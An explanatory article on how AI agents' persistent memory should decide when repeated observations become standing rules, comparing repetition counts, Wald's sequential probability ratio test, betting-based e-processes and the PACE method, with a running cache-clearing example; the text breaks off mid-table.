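# When should an AI agent's memory turn repeated observations into standing rules?

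## Observations, rules and the two ways of being wrong

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files, call other programs and read the results. The model's parameters stay fixed between tasks, so whatever an agent learns while working is lost when the session ends unless the surrounding software saves it in a persistent memory. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three operations on such a memory. Formation turns the events of a task into possible memories; evolution merges, corrects or discards them; and retrieval selects what goes into the model's input when it next has to act.

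Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, imagines a debugging assistant that spends a week on one large codebase. Without memory, it relearns the directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. With memory, it can recall single events, and it can also notice that something keeps happening and write a rule for future work. There is disagreement about how much evidence, and what kind, the agent should have before it writes such a rule.

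Some stored text loads at the start of every session, and some loads only when it looks relevant. Claude Code, a coding agent, uses both methods. According to Anthropic's documentation, each session begins with the project's CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions written by people, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, an index of notes that Claude writes for itself. Claude opens the detailed notes, which are in separate files, on demand. Users can also tie a rule to certain file paths so that it loads only when Claude works on a matching file. OpenAI's documentation page *Memories* says that its coding agent, Codex, builds notes in the background by waiting for a conversation to go idle, extracting what seems useful and adding it to future sessions. Neither loading method forces the model to follow the text, and Anthropic describes its memory files as "context, not enforced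 configuration".

### Episodes, candidates and standing rules

An episode is the stored record of one task or session, before anyone draws a general conclusion from it. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, producing three episodes. "The user prefers DD/MM/YYYY" differs from these records because it applies to dates the agent has yet to write. Psychologists distinguish episodic from semantic memory in roughly this way, and many agent designs copy the distinction.

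The general statement can be a candidate rule, which the agent has formed but does not yet act on as settled, or a standing rule, which guides later sessions without anyone arguing for it again. The wording may be identical in both cases. Promotion turns a candidate rule into a standing rule, and retirement stops a standing rule from guiding later sessions. Du says the hard question is when an episode should "graduate", and reports that most current systems settle it with crude heuristics.

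The running example is a coding agent working on a project whose build system keeps a cache, a store of already compiled pieces that makes the next build faster. The agent suspects that tests fail when the cache has not been cleared. Tests on this project fail 10% of the time for unrelated reasons. This is the baseline rate, which is how often the event happens when the suspected pattern is not real. If the suspicion is right, tests fail 40% of the time with an uncleared cache. The candidate rule is "always clear the cache first", but every clearing forces a slow rebuild.

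A single run settles very little here. One failure in ten would happen anyway, and even if the cache is to blame, six uncleared runs out of ten pass. (A real agent would also have to estimate the two percentages, which the example simply grants.)

### From observation to retirement

A rule starts with observations, such as a record that a test run failed and that the cache was full of old data. The agent needs to record passes as well as failures, because it can't tell from failures alone whether the test fails 10% or 40% of the time.

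Next the agent groups episodes by deciding which of them are instances of the same thing. If the grouping is too loose, a network timeout and a missing symbol both count as "tests failed, cache not cleared", even though only the missing symbol could have anything to do with a cache. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) treats such mistakes as a separate hazard. Its benchmark for memory writing can deliberately merge or split groups of observations to test how grouping errors affect each promotion policy.

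Then the agent proposes a rule. A language model usually drafts it, often as part of consolidation, the rewriting of many episodes into a shorter and more general memory. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the record of a past run usually shows only whether the run succeeded or failed, so whoever draws a lesson from it has to guess which action was responsible. For example, the agent that left the cache alone may also have updated a library in the same session. A verifier, an outside check such as a unit test that shows whether an outcome was right, helps only partly because it can establish that the run failed but not why.

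A draft rule should have to pass a check before it is promoted to live memory. Some systems have such a check, but many do not. The consolidation prompt in *H-Mem* (2026), for example, asks for at least two distinct sources. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sorted 435 works on agents with persistent state by the stages they touch. It counted 269 that deal with retrieval and 200 that deal with writing, but only 87 that deal with validation, mostly implicitly. It calls validation "the missing gate".

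After promotion the agent applies the rule. It clears the cache before each test run and no longer asks whether it should.

The last step, which may never happen, is retiring the rule. Somebody may repair the build system, for example, so that clearing the cache achieves nothing. There is even less research on this part of the process. Ding and colleagues found 66 works that touch on forgetting and 27 that touch on rollback, which means undoing decisions that a bad record caused. Models also struggle to notice that a memory has expired. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested cases in which a later observation invalidates an earlier memory without openly contradicting it, and the best model reached 55.2% accuracy.

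### False promotion and missed promotion

An agent can make two kinds of error. False promotion is making a pattern a rule when the pattern is not real or does not hold where the agent will apply the rule. Missed promotion is leaving a real and useful pattern as a candidate, or never proposing it.

In the running example, a missed promotion leads to three extra failures in every ten uncleared runs, and the agent may investigate each one from scratch. A false promotion adds a slow, unnecessary rebuild before every test run. It may also keep the agent from finding the real cause of the failures, because an agent that believes it has already dealt with the cause has less reason to look further.

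Both errors appeared in an experiment at MIT. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left thirteen agents on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with no assigned task and separate files for events and general knowledge. They then gave the agents measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time, and edited the knowledge files. Deleting the entries on a technique impaired performance on the task that needed it, while deleting a false belief improved performance.

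Lee and colleagues collected 355 runs in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model acting as judge traced 184 of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 70 of them the item was wrong, and in 41 it was valid but applied outside its scope, which also counts as false promotion if the rule was stored without its limits. The judge found no link to memory in the remaining 171, and agents do sometimes fail by chance. On average, all the memory systems in the study beat the memoryless agent, three established ones by only one or two points and the researchers' own by more than ten. These averages hide the individual tasks that memory broke, so Lee and colleagues also report how often memory fixes a failing task and how often it breaks a working one.

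### Why a false rule costs more than a false note

A false standing rule that loads at the start of every session does harm wherever it applies, while a false note inside one episode does harm only when the agent retrieves that episode. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studied logs of an agent that writes a reflection after each failed attempt and reads it before the next. When its task was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, the agent wrote fourteen reflections in a row about a tomato and a microwave. The model was GPT-3.5, which is long outdated, and the confusion stayed within that one task. The paper notes that in a design with a shared rule library, two agreeing votes would entrench a false rule and carry it into every task.

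A model can also give a general statement more weight than the evidence behind it. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) used 256 synthetic tasks, each with two interchangeable tools and a log of at least 180 past runs per tool that showed which was more reliable. In one condition, the previous run had used the better tool and failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that failure, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run, with both the lesson and the full log in view. The lesson contained no information about the tools that wasn't already in the log, but the model chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

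That result is an average over eleven models, which varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in this condition, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time. Most of the effect came from tasks with no note in the log that failures were independent, where a recent failure might reasonably suggest a current fault. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes a starker case, in which an agent's memory had tied a doubling operation to the word "Tuesday". Given a sum that mentioned Tuesday, the agent identified 61 as the right answer but still answered 122. This weakness may well disappear as models improve.

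Even an agent that isn't gullible will have this problem, because a rule changes the evidence it sees later. Once the agent always clears the cache, it never again sees a test run with an uncleared one. Its tests then fail 10% of the time whether or not the cache ever caused trouble, so even a thousand more sessions cannot show that the agent was wrong. If the agent instead fails to make a rule it should have made, it keeps seeing runs with an uncleared cache and has more chances to notice its mistake.

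Learning researchers call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. A learner that avoids whatever once went badly stops collecting the experience that would correct a mistaken judgment. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias can arise even when the learner only samples less after bad results. In one example, a learner samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive and only one more if it is negative. The option's true average is zero, and its payoffs have a standard deviation of 1. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time, even though the learner averages its samples correctly. Du describes the same problem in an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain call to an outside service always returns an error, and so never makes the call again.

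An agent sometimes discovers by chance that a rule is wrong. One of the island agents had recorded as fact that a rock could not be placed, but it tried again from a greater height and succeeded. Some wrong rules are easier to detect than others. If an agent wrongly believes that a user wants dates in DD/MM/YYYY, it will keep writing them that way and the user will keep correcting them. Errors are most likely to go unnoticed in rules that require the agent to avoid something or to take a precaution every time.

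### Two measures of false promotion

Papers report false promotion in two ways and often use the same name for both. The false-promotion probability is the chance that the agent promotes a given pattern when it is not real. The false share is the fraction of promoted rules that are false. A statistical test's error level limits the false-promotion probability, but the false share also depends on how many of the patterns the agent suspected were real.

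Suppose an agent watches ten independent test runs with an uncleared cache and promotes the rule if three or more fail. If the cache is harmless, the agent still promotes the rule with probability 0.070. If the cache causes failures, the agent misses the pattern with probability 0.167. Across a hundred suspicions of this kind, ten of them real, it promotes about 6.3 false rules and 8.3 true ones, so 43% of the promoted rules are false. If fifty of the hundred are real, that share falls to about 8%, even though the probability of promoting a rule when the suspicion is false is 7% in both cases.

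The study by Qi and colleagues shows how widely false share and false-promotion probability can differ in practice. Its "false promotion" column equals one minus precision, which makes it a false share. The study used 120 candidate memories from real agent logs, 53 of which human labellers had not approved. A policy of promoting whatever recurs promoted all 120, so its false share was 0.442 and its false-promotion probability was 100%. The 0.442 is easy to misread as the share of bad candidates that were promoted. A stricter policy promoted 31 candidates, of which one was unapproved, giving a false share of 3.2% and a false-promotion probability of 1.9%, but it missed more than half of the good candidates.

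Five positions on promotion follow: counting repetitions and promoting at a set number, running a sequential statistical test that weighs each observation as it arrives, watching for departures from a baseline, trying the rule out before adopting it, and keeping the episodes while writing few rules. Their defenders disagree about whether repeated observations are independent evidence, how high the threshold should be, how a rule should be demoted, and what to do about attackers who fabricate the repetitions.

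## The case for counting repetitions

The simplest way to decide when a candidate rule should become a standing rule is to count repetitions. The agent promotes the candidate once it has seen the pattern two or three times. This takes almost no computation, because the software only has to add one to a number and compare it with a limit. It is also easy to inspect, since a user who wonders why a rule exists can read the episodes behind it and disagree.

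An agent can also count repetitions when it can't use stricter methods. No unit test shows whether a user prefers short emails, so an agent that insisted on a verifier could never learn that preference. A statistical test needs a baseline rate and a guess at how often the event would happen if the pattern were real, and an agent in its second week on a project may have neither. Requiring two or three repetitions still screens out one-off accidents, like the single unlucky runs that produced bad lessons in Nakayashiki's experiment.

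A low threshold is quite accurate when coincidences are rare. Someone who doesn't care about date formats will almost never correct one, so the three corrections in Du's example are strong evidence of a preference. Even if such a person corrected the format in 1% of documents, three or more corrections would appear in twenty documents only 0.1% of the time.

When a user states a preference, there is nothing to count. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which describes how ChatGPT builds its memory, lists as its first goal that users should have to say something only once. In April 2024, ChatGPT began saving notes, mostly in response to strong cues such as a request to remember something. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn on many past conversations. The 2026 version updates entries as time passes, so a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one, and users can read and correct a summary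 of the memory. OpenAI doesn't give a number of repetitions or any other threshold for inferences from a user's behaviour, so outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT counts repetitions at all.

### What different systems count

Several other designs have published their numbers. Most of them settle on two or three, but they count different things. (ExpeL and ACE, two systems that learn from past attempts, also attach vote counters to the rules they already hold.)

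OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, counts how often its agent looks up each note. The agent keeps daily notes, and at three each morning a process called dreaming decides which of them belong in MEMORY.md, the long-term memory file. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* divides the process into three phases. The first gathers recent material and removes duplicates, the second looks for recurring themes, and only the third promotes notes to MEMORY.md. By default, according to OpenClaw's *Memory*, a note needs at least three recalls, at least three distinct queries that found it, and an overall score of at least 0.75. Notes also have a maximum age of 30 days.

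These defaults now apply to both the nightly run and the command users can run manually. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Memory* listed a score of 0.75 and two distinct queries for the manual command but 0.8 and three for the nightly run, so a note could pass the manual run and fail the nightly one. Dreaming was off by default in that version and is now on.

The score is a weighted sum of six signals:

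| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the searches that found the note | 0.30 |
| How often the note came up | 0.24 |
| Variety of the queries | 0.15 |
| Recency | 0.15 |
| Recurrence over several days | 0.10 |
| Density of concepts in the note | 0.06 |

A note with the maximum score on the first three reaches 0.69, so it normally also needs some recency or recurrence, though the earlier phases can raise its score slightly. Another command prints the score breakdown for any candidate.

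None of the six signals measures whether the note is true. Suppose the agent has written down that tests fail when the cache has not been cleared. Almost any search about failing tests will return this note, even if a network timeout caused the failures. Three differently worded searches satisfy both counting gates, whether the note solved the problem or wasted an hour. A recall count measures how often searches return a note, which is a sensible way to choose what to keep in a file of limited size but very weak evidence that the agent should obey the note.

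OpenClaw blocks one feedback loop. Before the agent learns from a transcript during dreaming, the software removes text that came from memory, so the agent cannot relearn its own notes as if they were new. It also excludes candidates from untrusted sources before ranking the rest.

*H-Mem* counts statements extracted from conversations. It prompts a language model to split conversations into as many small claims as it can, and consolidation requires at least two of these claims as sources. Both can come from the same conversation, so a user who mentions a plan twice in one afternoon meets the minimum. *H-Mem* does not test the two-source requirement separately.

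*H-Mem* tests a gentler use of repetition, as part of how it ranks memories. One factor in the ranking shrinks with age, but more slowly for memories that the system has consolidated more often. After a year, the factor falls to 37% of its starting value for a memory with no reinforcement. For a memory consolidated three times, it is still at 55% a year after the last consolidation. Removing the factor lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.1% on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. Because the factor combines repetition with recency, the drop doesn't show how much counting repetitions contributed.

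In *Proactive Memory for Event-Driven LLM Agents*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) test a possible regularity by counting the days that support it and the days that contradict it. Their agent watches a stream of events from a person, a home or a code repository and decides when to offer help. About once a week, a language model proposes regularities, such as "after getting home on a weekday, this person goes for a walk". The software then replays the stored history to test each one. A day on which the trigger occurred supports the regularity if the expected behaviour followed within the time window, and counts against it otherwise. Days with missing data count neither way, and no date counts more than once.

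The regularity becomes active when it meets three conditions. At least three days must support it. Its confidence, the share of triggered days on which the behaviour followed, must be at least 0.5. Its lift, the confidence divided by the share of all comparable days on which the behaviour happens, must be at least 1.0. If the person goes for a walk on 60% of the days when the trigger is getting home, but on 80% of comparable days overall, the lift is 0.75 and the regularity fails, because getting home doesn't make a walk more likely.

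This gate seems to help. Without it, the agent's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 48.8% to 42.7% on physical activity, from 58.6% to 54.4% in homes and from 55.4% to 48.1% on code. Precision and recall both fell in all three settings, so the gate did more than make the agent cautious. But Li and colleagues removed all three conditions together, so the experiment doesn't show whether three days was a good threshold. The absolute scores depend on who labels the data. When a separate team relabelled a sample, the score for homes dropped from 68.7% to 55.6%.

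The thresholds suit habits better than causes of failure. In the running example, a cache that does cause failures gives a confidence of only 0.4. That is four times the baseline rate but below the 0.5 threshold, so with enough data the gate would reject a real pattern. The lift condition, by contrast, is lenient, because a trigger that makes no difference will still have a measured lift of 1.0 or above about half the time by chance.

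Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, count successful predictions. Their agent, StepLearn, can form a hypothesis after a single action and use it from the next step until the episode ends. The hypothesis must be promoted before it can guide later episodes. Each hypothesis includes when it applies, what to do, what should happen next and what would count as failure. One recorded hypothesis was that clicking the account link on a shopping site's home page would change the web address and bring the task closer to completion.

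The agent cannot see a hypothesis while it is being tested. When the agent happens to choose a matching action, the software fixes the prediction before the action runs, then checks it against the result. The episode in which the hypothesis arose doesn't count, and each later episode supplies at most one verdict. A hypothesis is promoted only if at least two episodes support it and at least 0.67 of all verdicts are favourable. Read literally, that threshold rules out two successes in three (0.667), so a hypothesis with one failure needs three successes.

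With GPT-5-mini, StepLearn completed 59.9% of the web-browsing tasks in WebArena-Lite and 84.0% of the simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. The strongest rival completed 55.6% and 71.3%. Zhao and colleagues switched off several other components to see what each contributed, but they did not try other values for the promotion threshold, which they call a "heuristic evidence gate".

Its weakness is the lack of a baseline. Suppose the hypothesis is "build from a cleared cache and the tests will pass", but the cache is harmless and tests pass 90% of the time anyway. The first two verdicts will both be favourable 81% of the time, and the agent will then adopt a useless rule. Measuring lift would expose the problem, given enough data, because tests would pass just as often without clearing the cache.

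### One episode or two

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing the number of repetitions. Its agents traded in a simulated market and could update a memory after each of five learning episodes. The researchers froze copies of the memory along the way and tested them on episodes the agents could not learn from. They ran every method with two models, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3.

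Two of the methods stored the same kind of rule and retrieved it in the same way. Each rule included observable market conditions, a strategy and an instruction. Under "single-evidence memory", a rule became active as soon as the model proposed it. Under "consolidated memory", it stayed pending until two episodes had produced proposals with the same conditions and strategy.

Lin and colleagues scored both methods against an agent without memory, using investment returns minus penalties for breaking trading limits. On new episodes that resembled the learning ones, the one-episode method scored 0.460 below the memoryless agent and the two-episode method 0.036 below. On episodes with changed conditions, the one-episode method scored 0.166 below and the two-episode method 0.062 above. Waiting for a second episode avoided most of the harm but produced hardly any benefit. With only five episodes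 to learn from, many rules may never have received a second proposal, in which case the agent would have behaved much as if it had no memory.

The methods' ranking changed when the market changed. In some runs, three episodes followed one relationship and the next two followed its opposite. After those two, the one-episode method had improved by 0.716 relative to the memoryless agent, while the two-episode method had fallen by 0.180. Requiring two proposals should slow revision, since a replacement rule needs two as well, although the model could cancel a rule outright. But the one-episode method also had more to recover, because it had started 0.628 below the memoryless agent. None of the study's revision effects remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

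The other differences are also small compared with the noise. In a separate check, the researchers gave the two-episode method the same five episodes in different orders, and its gain varied from 0.479 to 2.355. The experiment provides weak evidence for requiring two episodes rather than one, and no evidence about requiring three or more.

It also shows how a count can go wrong. The second proposal only had to repeat the first, whether or not it followed a profitable episode. A model biased toward a particular strategy will suggest it twice whatever the market does, so the count reflects the model's bias.

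### Three failures in the running example

Suppose the coding agent promotes "always clear the cache first" after three failures with an uncleared cache. If the cache is harmless, each run still fails with probability 0.1. The number of failures in twenty independent runs follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of three or more is

1 − 0.9²⁰ − 20(0.1)(0.9¹⁹) − 190(0.1²)(0.9¹⁸) ≈ 0.32.

So the agent adopts a useless rule about a third of the time. The result depends heavily on the baseline rate, which the count doesn't account for. With a baseline of 1%, the same calculation gives 0.1%, as in the date-format example, and with 30%, it gives 96%.

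If the count never expires, a false promotion will eventually happen. Failures occur once every ten runs on average, so the third comes after an average of 30 runs, and the chance of at least three failures within 100 runs is 99.8%. An agent that runs tests all day will reach 100 runs within a week. The table compares some alternatives.

| Promotion rule | If the cache is harmless | If the cache is to blame |
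|---|---|---|
| Three failures, no expiry | Promotes after 30 runs on average | Promotes after 7.5 runs on average |
| Three failures within any ten consecutive runs | Promotes after about 75 runs on average | Promotes after about 7.8 runs on average |
| Three failures in a fixed set of twenty runs | Promotes 32% of the time | Promotes 99.6% of the time |
| Five failures in a fixed set of twenty runs | Promotes 4.3% of the time | Promotes 94.9% of the time |

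Recording the total number of runs, not just the failures, makes the largest difference. Five failures in twenty runs is a rate of 25%, halfway between the 10% and 40% that the agent is trying to tell apart, and passes now count as evidence against the rule. A false promotion is also no longer certain to happen eventually, because the failure rate with a harmless cache settles near 10% over many runs and stays below the threshold. The agent still has to decide when to check the rate. If it checks after every run and promotes the rule once it has at least three failures and a failure rate of at least 25%, it will wrongly promote the rule for a harmless cache about 14% of the time. Most of those mistakes happen in the first twelve runs, when three chance failures are enough to reach 25%.

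A time window stops old coincidences from accumulating. Requiring the three failures to fall within ten consecutive runs makes false promotion much slower and barely delays a true one. But it only postpones the mistake, because every new run could complete a chance cluster. Windows measured in days are less predictable because the number of runs in them can vary. A 30-day window will contain three or more chance failures 59% of the time with one uncleared run a day, and it hardly restricts anything with five.

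Counting distinct sessions fixes a different fault, which is that agents often retry and inflate the count. If a test fails for some unrelated reason and the agent runs it twice more in the same session with the same result, a raw count records three failures from one cause. With one such test per session, the agent would make a rule about a harmless cache after ten sessions on average. Counting each session once raises that average back to 30. Li and colleagues do this by date, and Zhao and colleagues by episode. Counting sessions doesn't correct for the baseline rate, and separate sessions can still share a cause, such as a test server that is down all week.

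## The case for a sequential statistical test

A threshold that is safe for one check can fail when an agent checks after every session. In the running example, requiring five failures in a fixed set of twenty runs gives a 4.3% chance of promoting a rule about a harmless cache. Suppose the agent instead calculates a p-value after each run, the chance of seeing at least that many failures if the cache is harmless, and promotes the rule the first time the p-value is 0.05 or lower. Two failures in the first three runs are now enough, as are three in the first eight or four in the first fourteen. These extra chances raise the probability of a false promotion within twenty runs to 9.1%, and that probability keeps rising with further checks.

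Statisticians call this problem optional stopping. Medical researchers ran into it when they began analysing trials still under way. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts McPherson's figures: ten unadjusted looks at the accumulating data raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%. Requiring a p-value of 1.07% at each look brings the rate back to 5%, but only if the researchers know in advance that they will look ten times. An agent that works indefinitely has no fixed number of looks. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, studied companies that compare two versions of a web page and watch the results come in. They note that stopping the first time the p-value reaches the significance threshold is certain to produce a false positive eventually.

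Collecting more data doesn't fix the false positives caused by repeated testing. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which respondents had no real preferences and computed a p-value after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. Ordinary p-values produced far too many false positives, while a test designed for continuous monitoring kept the false positive rate below 5%. Sengupta (2026) concludes in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* that fixed-sample tests are "invalid by construction" for agents, because agents inspect their own statistics every round.

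### Wald's test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing. It suits someone who checks the evidence after every observation. The test compares two hypotheses that each assign a definite probability to every outcome. Here, one hypothesis is that tests with an uncleared cache fail 10% of the time, and the other is that they fail 40% of the time.

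The agent first calculates how much more or less probable each outcome is if the pattern is real. A failure is 0.4/0.1 = 4 times as probable, and a pass is 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 times as probable. If the runs are independent, the agent can multiply these ratios to get the likelihood ratio of the whole record, but it is easier to add their logarithms, called log-likelihood ratios, to a running score. Each failure adds ln 4 = 1.39, and each pass adds ln(2/3) = −0.41.

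The agent keeps observing while the likelihood ratio lies between a lower limit A and an upper limit B. It promotes the candidate to a standing rule if the ratio reaches B and drops it if the ratio falls to A.

The limits depend on the errors that the agent can tolerate. Let α be the false-promotion probability and β the probability of missing a real pattern. Every record that ends in promotion is at least B times as probable if the pattern is real as it is if the pattern is not real. The probabilities of all these records add up to 1 − β in the first case and α in the second, so

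1 − β ≥ Bα.

The records that end with the agent dropping the candidate give, by the same argument,

β ≤ A(1 − α).

If the ratio always landed exactly on a limit, both statements would be equalities. Solving them gives Wald's limits, B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α). *Sequential probability ratio test*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, derives the limits this way.

With targets of 5% for false promotion and 10% for missed promotion, B is 18 and A is about 0.105. On the logarithmic scale the limits are 2.89 and −2.25.

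Three straight failures score 4.16, and the agent promotes the rule. Two score 2.77, just short of the threshold. Passes lower the score, so a third failure is enough only if it comes by the sixth run, a fourth by the tenth, and a fifth by the fourteenth. Six straight passes bring the score to −2.43, and the agent drops the candidate. The test therefore often promotes a rule after three failures, as a simple count would, but it requires more failures when there are many passes between them.

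The number of observations needed also depends on the baseline rate. Suppose tests fail 30% of the time anyway and would fail 60% of the time if the cache were to blame. Each failure doubles the likelihood ratio, so the agent needs five in a row to reach 18. In Du's date-format example, suppose a user corrects the format in 1% of documents without a real preference and in 50% with one. A single correction multiplies the ratio by 50, which is enough for promotion.

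### How many runs the test needs

By Wald's identity, the average length of the test is the average final score divided by the average change in score per run. If the cache is to blame, the score rises by an average of 0.4 × 1.39 − 0.6 × 0.41 ≈ 0.31 per run. It ends near 2.89 nine times in ten and near −2.25 otherwise, for an average of 2.38, so the test takes about 8 runs on average. If the cache is harmless, the score falls by an average of about 0.23 per run and ends at an average of −1.99, so the test takes about 9 runs.

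Both estimates ignore overshoot, the amount by which the last observation carries the score past the limit. For example, three straight failures bring the score to 4.16, well above the limit of 2.89. Averaged over all possible sequences, the test takes about 9.5 runs if the cache causes the failures and 9.8 if it is harmless. The actual error probabilities are 3.0% and 8.9%, both below their targets.

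Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that Wald's limits only keep the sum of the two error rates below α + β, so one of them can exceed its target. The slightly wider limits 1/α and β keep each error rate within its target. In the running example, these limits are 20 and 0.1, and a third failure has to come by the fifth run instead of the sixth. Fischer and Ramdas also show how to enlarge each step so that the score doesn't overshoot 1/α, which lets the test stop earlier with the same guarantee.

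The table compares the SPRT with a simple count, the smallest fixed sample that meets both targets, and the betting test described below.

| Method | Promotes if the cache is harmless | Misses if the cache is to blame | Average runs if the cache is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three failures, no expiry | Eventually certain | Never | 7.5 |
| Five failures in a fixed set of 18 runs | 2.8% | 9.4% | 18 |
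| SPRT with limits 18 and 0.105 | 3.0% | 8.9% | 9.5 |
| Betting test, promotes at wealth 20 | 2.8% | Never, given enough runs | About 12 |

The SPRT makes nearly the same errors as the fixed sample with about half the runs, and no other method could do much better. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test with error probabilities no larger than those of an SPRT needs at least as many observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is correct. The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) call the result "unexpectedly strong", because one might expect a test could finish sooner under one hypothesis by taking longer under the other.

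The theorem requires the observations to be independent and to come from the same distribution, which must be one of the two stated in advance. It also compares tests using the SPRT's actual error rates, not the target rates used to calculate Wald's approximate limits. If the truth lies between the two hypotheses, the SPRT is no longer optimal, and Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that it can then take longer on average than a fixed-sample test. In the running example, it would make more mistakes but not take much longer. If an uncleared cache makes tests fail 20% of the time, twice the baseline rate, the agent promotes the rule only about 30% of the time.

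### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

An SPRT has to end in one of two verdicts, but an agent may prefer to leave a suspicion open for months, check it whenever convenient and never formally reject it. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes tests that allow this and explains them in terms of gambling.

A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets before each test run that it will fail. The odds are fair if the cache is harmless. For example, a bet could multiply the gambler's wealth by 4 after a failure and by 2/3 after a pass. With a failure rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money. If failures are more frequent, the bet is profitable on average. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the cache isn't harmless.

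The gambler's wealth is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence. If the pattern is not real, the average value of an e-process is at most 1, no matter when one stops. This must hold for every version of "not real". The bet above meets this condition for any failure rate up to 10%, because at lower rates the gambler loses money on average.

The multipliers 4 and 2/3 are the likelihood ratios that Wald's test uses. Ramdas and colleagues show that, for two fully specified hypotheses, betting by the likelihood ratio makes the logarithm of wealth grow fastest on average when the pattern is real. Unlike someone running Wald's test, the gambler doesn't have to commit to a lower limit or to any plan for when to stop.

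Continuous checking is safe because, if the pattern is not real, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). Suppose α is 1/20 and the gambler stops on reaching 20, and let p be the chance of getting there. Average wealth on stopping is at least 20p, but fair bets cannot raise the average above the starting wealth of 1, so p is at most 1/20.

The agent therefore promotes the rule when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. If the cache is harmless, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%, even if the agent checks after every run. The actual chance is about 2.8%, again because of overshoot. If the cache causes 40% of runs to fail, the betting test promotes the rule after about 12 runs on average.

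The guarantee limits the probability that a false suspicion becomes a rule, but it doesn't limit the share of rules that are false or how long the agent takes to promote a real pattern. If ten of a hundred such suspicions are real, the agent eventually promotes all ten and two or three of the others, so about 20% of its rules are false.

The agent also has to choose each bet before it sees the outcome, so it shouldn't count the runs that made it suspicious. Counting two early failures would give it a starting wealth of 16 instead of 1. One more failure in the next three runs would then be enough for promotion, and a harmless cache would fail that often 27% of the time. Zhao and colleagues' StepLearn avoids this mistake by not counting the episode in which a hypothesis arose.

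Ville's inequality assumes that each run has at most a 10% chance of failing, whatever happened in earlier runs. A test server that stays down all week violates this assumption.

The test also reacts slowly to a change that follows a long quiet period. After fifty runs with a harmless cache, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth averages about −11. If somebody then breaks the build system and the cache starts causing failures, the agent needs nearly 50 more runs to promote the rule, instead of 12. A monitoring score such as CUSUM avoids most of this delay because it never falls below zero.

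### PACE and the edits an agent makes to itself

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies a betting test to agents that rewrite their own instructions. A language model proposes a change to the agent's prompt, and the software tests the new prompt on a small set of problems. Most systems then follow a greedy rule, keeping the change if the score went up. ZayxShawn observes that an agent may repeat this hundreds of times on the same small set, which is equivalent to running hundreds of statistical tests without correction.

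Chance alone will let many useless edits through. Suppose an old prompt and a new one are equally good, and on each of ten problems exactly one of them is right. If each is equally likely to be right on any given problem, the new prompt will come out ahead 38% of the time.

PACE compares the old and new prompts on identical problems and ignores any problem that both get right or both get wrong. On each of the others, the gambler bets half of the current wealth that the new prompt succeeded. A win multiplies wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. PACE keeps the new prompt as soon as wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the problems run out first. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6. For the two equally good prompts that differ on ten problems, the chance of keeping the new one falls from 38% to 0.4%.

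Pairing also removes the need for a baseline rate. If the new prompt is no better, it should win at most half of the problems on which the two prompts' results differ, however hard the problems are.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, mainly on grade-school mathematics. The agent used 40 problems to decide which edits to keep, and ZayxShawn used a separate 120 only to measure each edit's effect. An edit counted as false if accuracy on the 120 problems didn't improve, and as harmful if it fell.

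The experiments had two regimes. In the controlled regime, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so the agent had one large improvement to find among many useless suggestions. In the stochastic regime, no large improvement was available, and the agent's answers varied randomly between attempts, as they do in ordinary use.

| Regime and model size | Edits kept per run (greedy / PACE) | False share (greedy / PACE) | Change in accuracy, in points (greedy / PACE) |
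|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled, 1.5B | 3.4 / 1.0 | 42% / 0% | +57 / +57 |
| Controlled, 3B | 3.0 / 1.0 | 30% / 0% | +54 / +74 |
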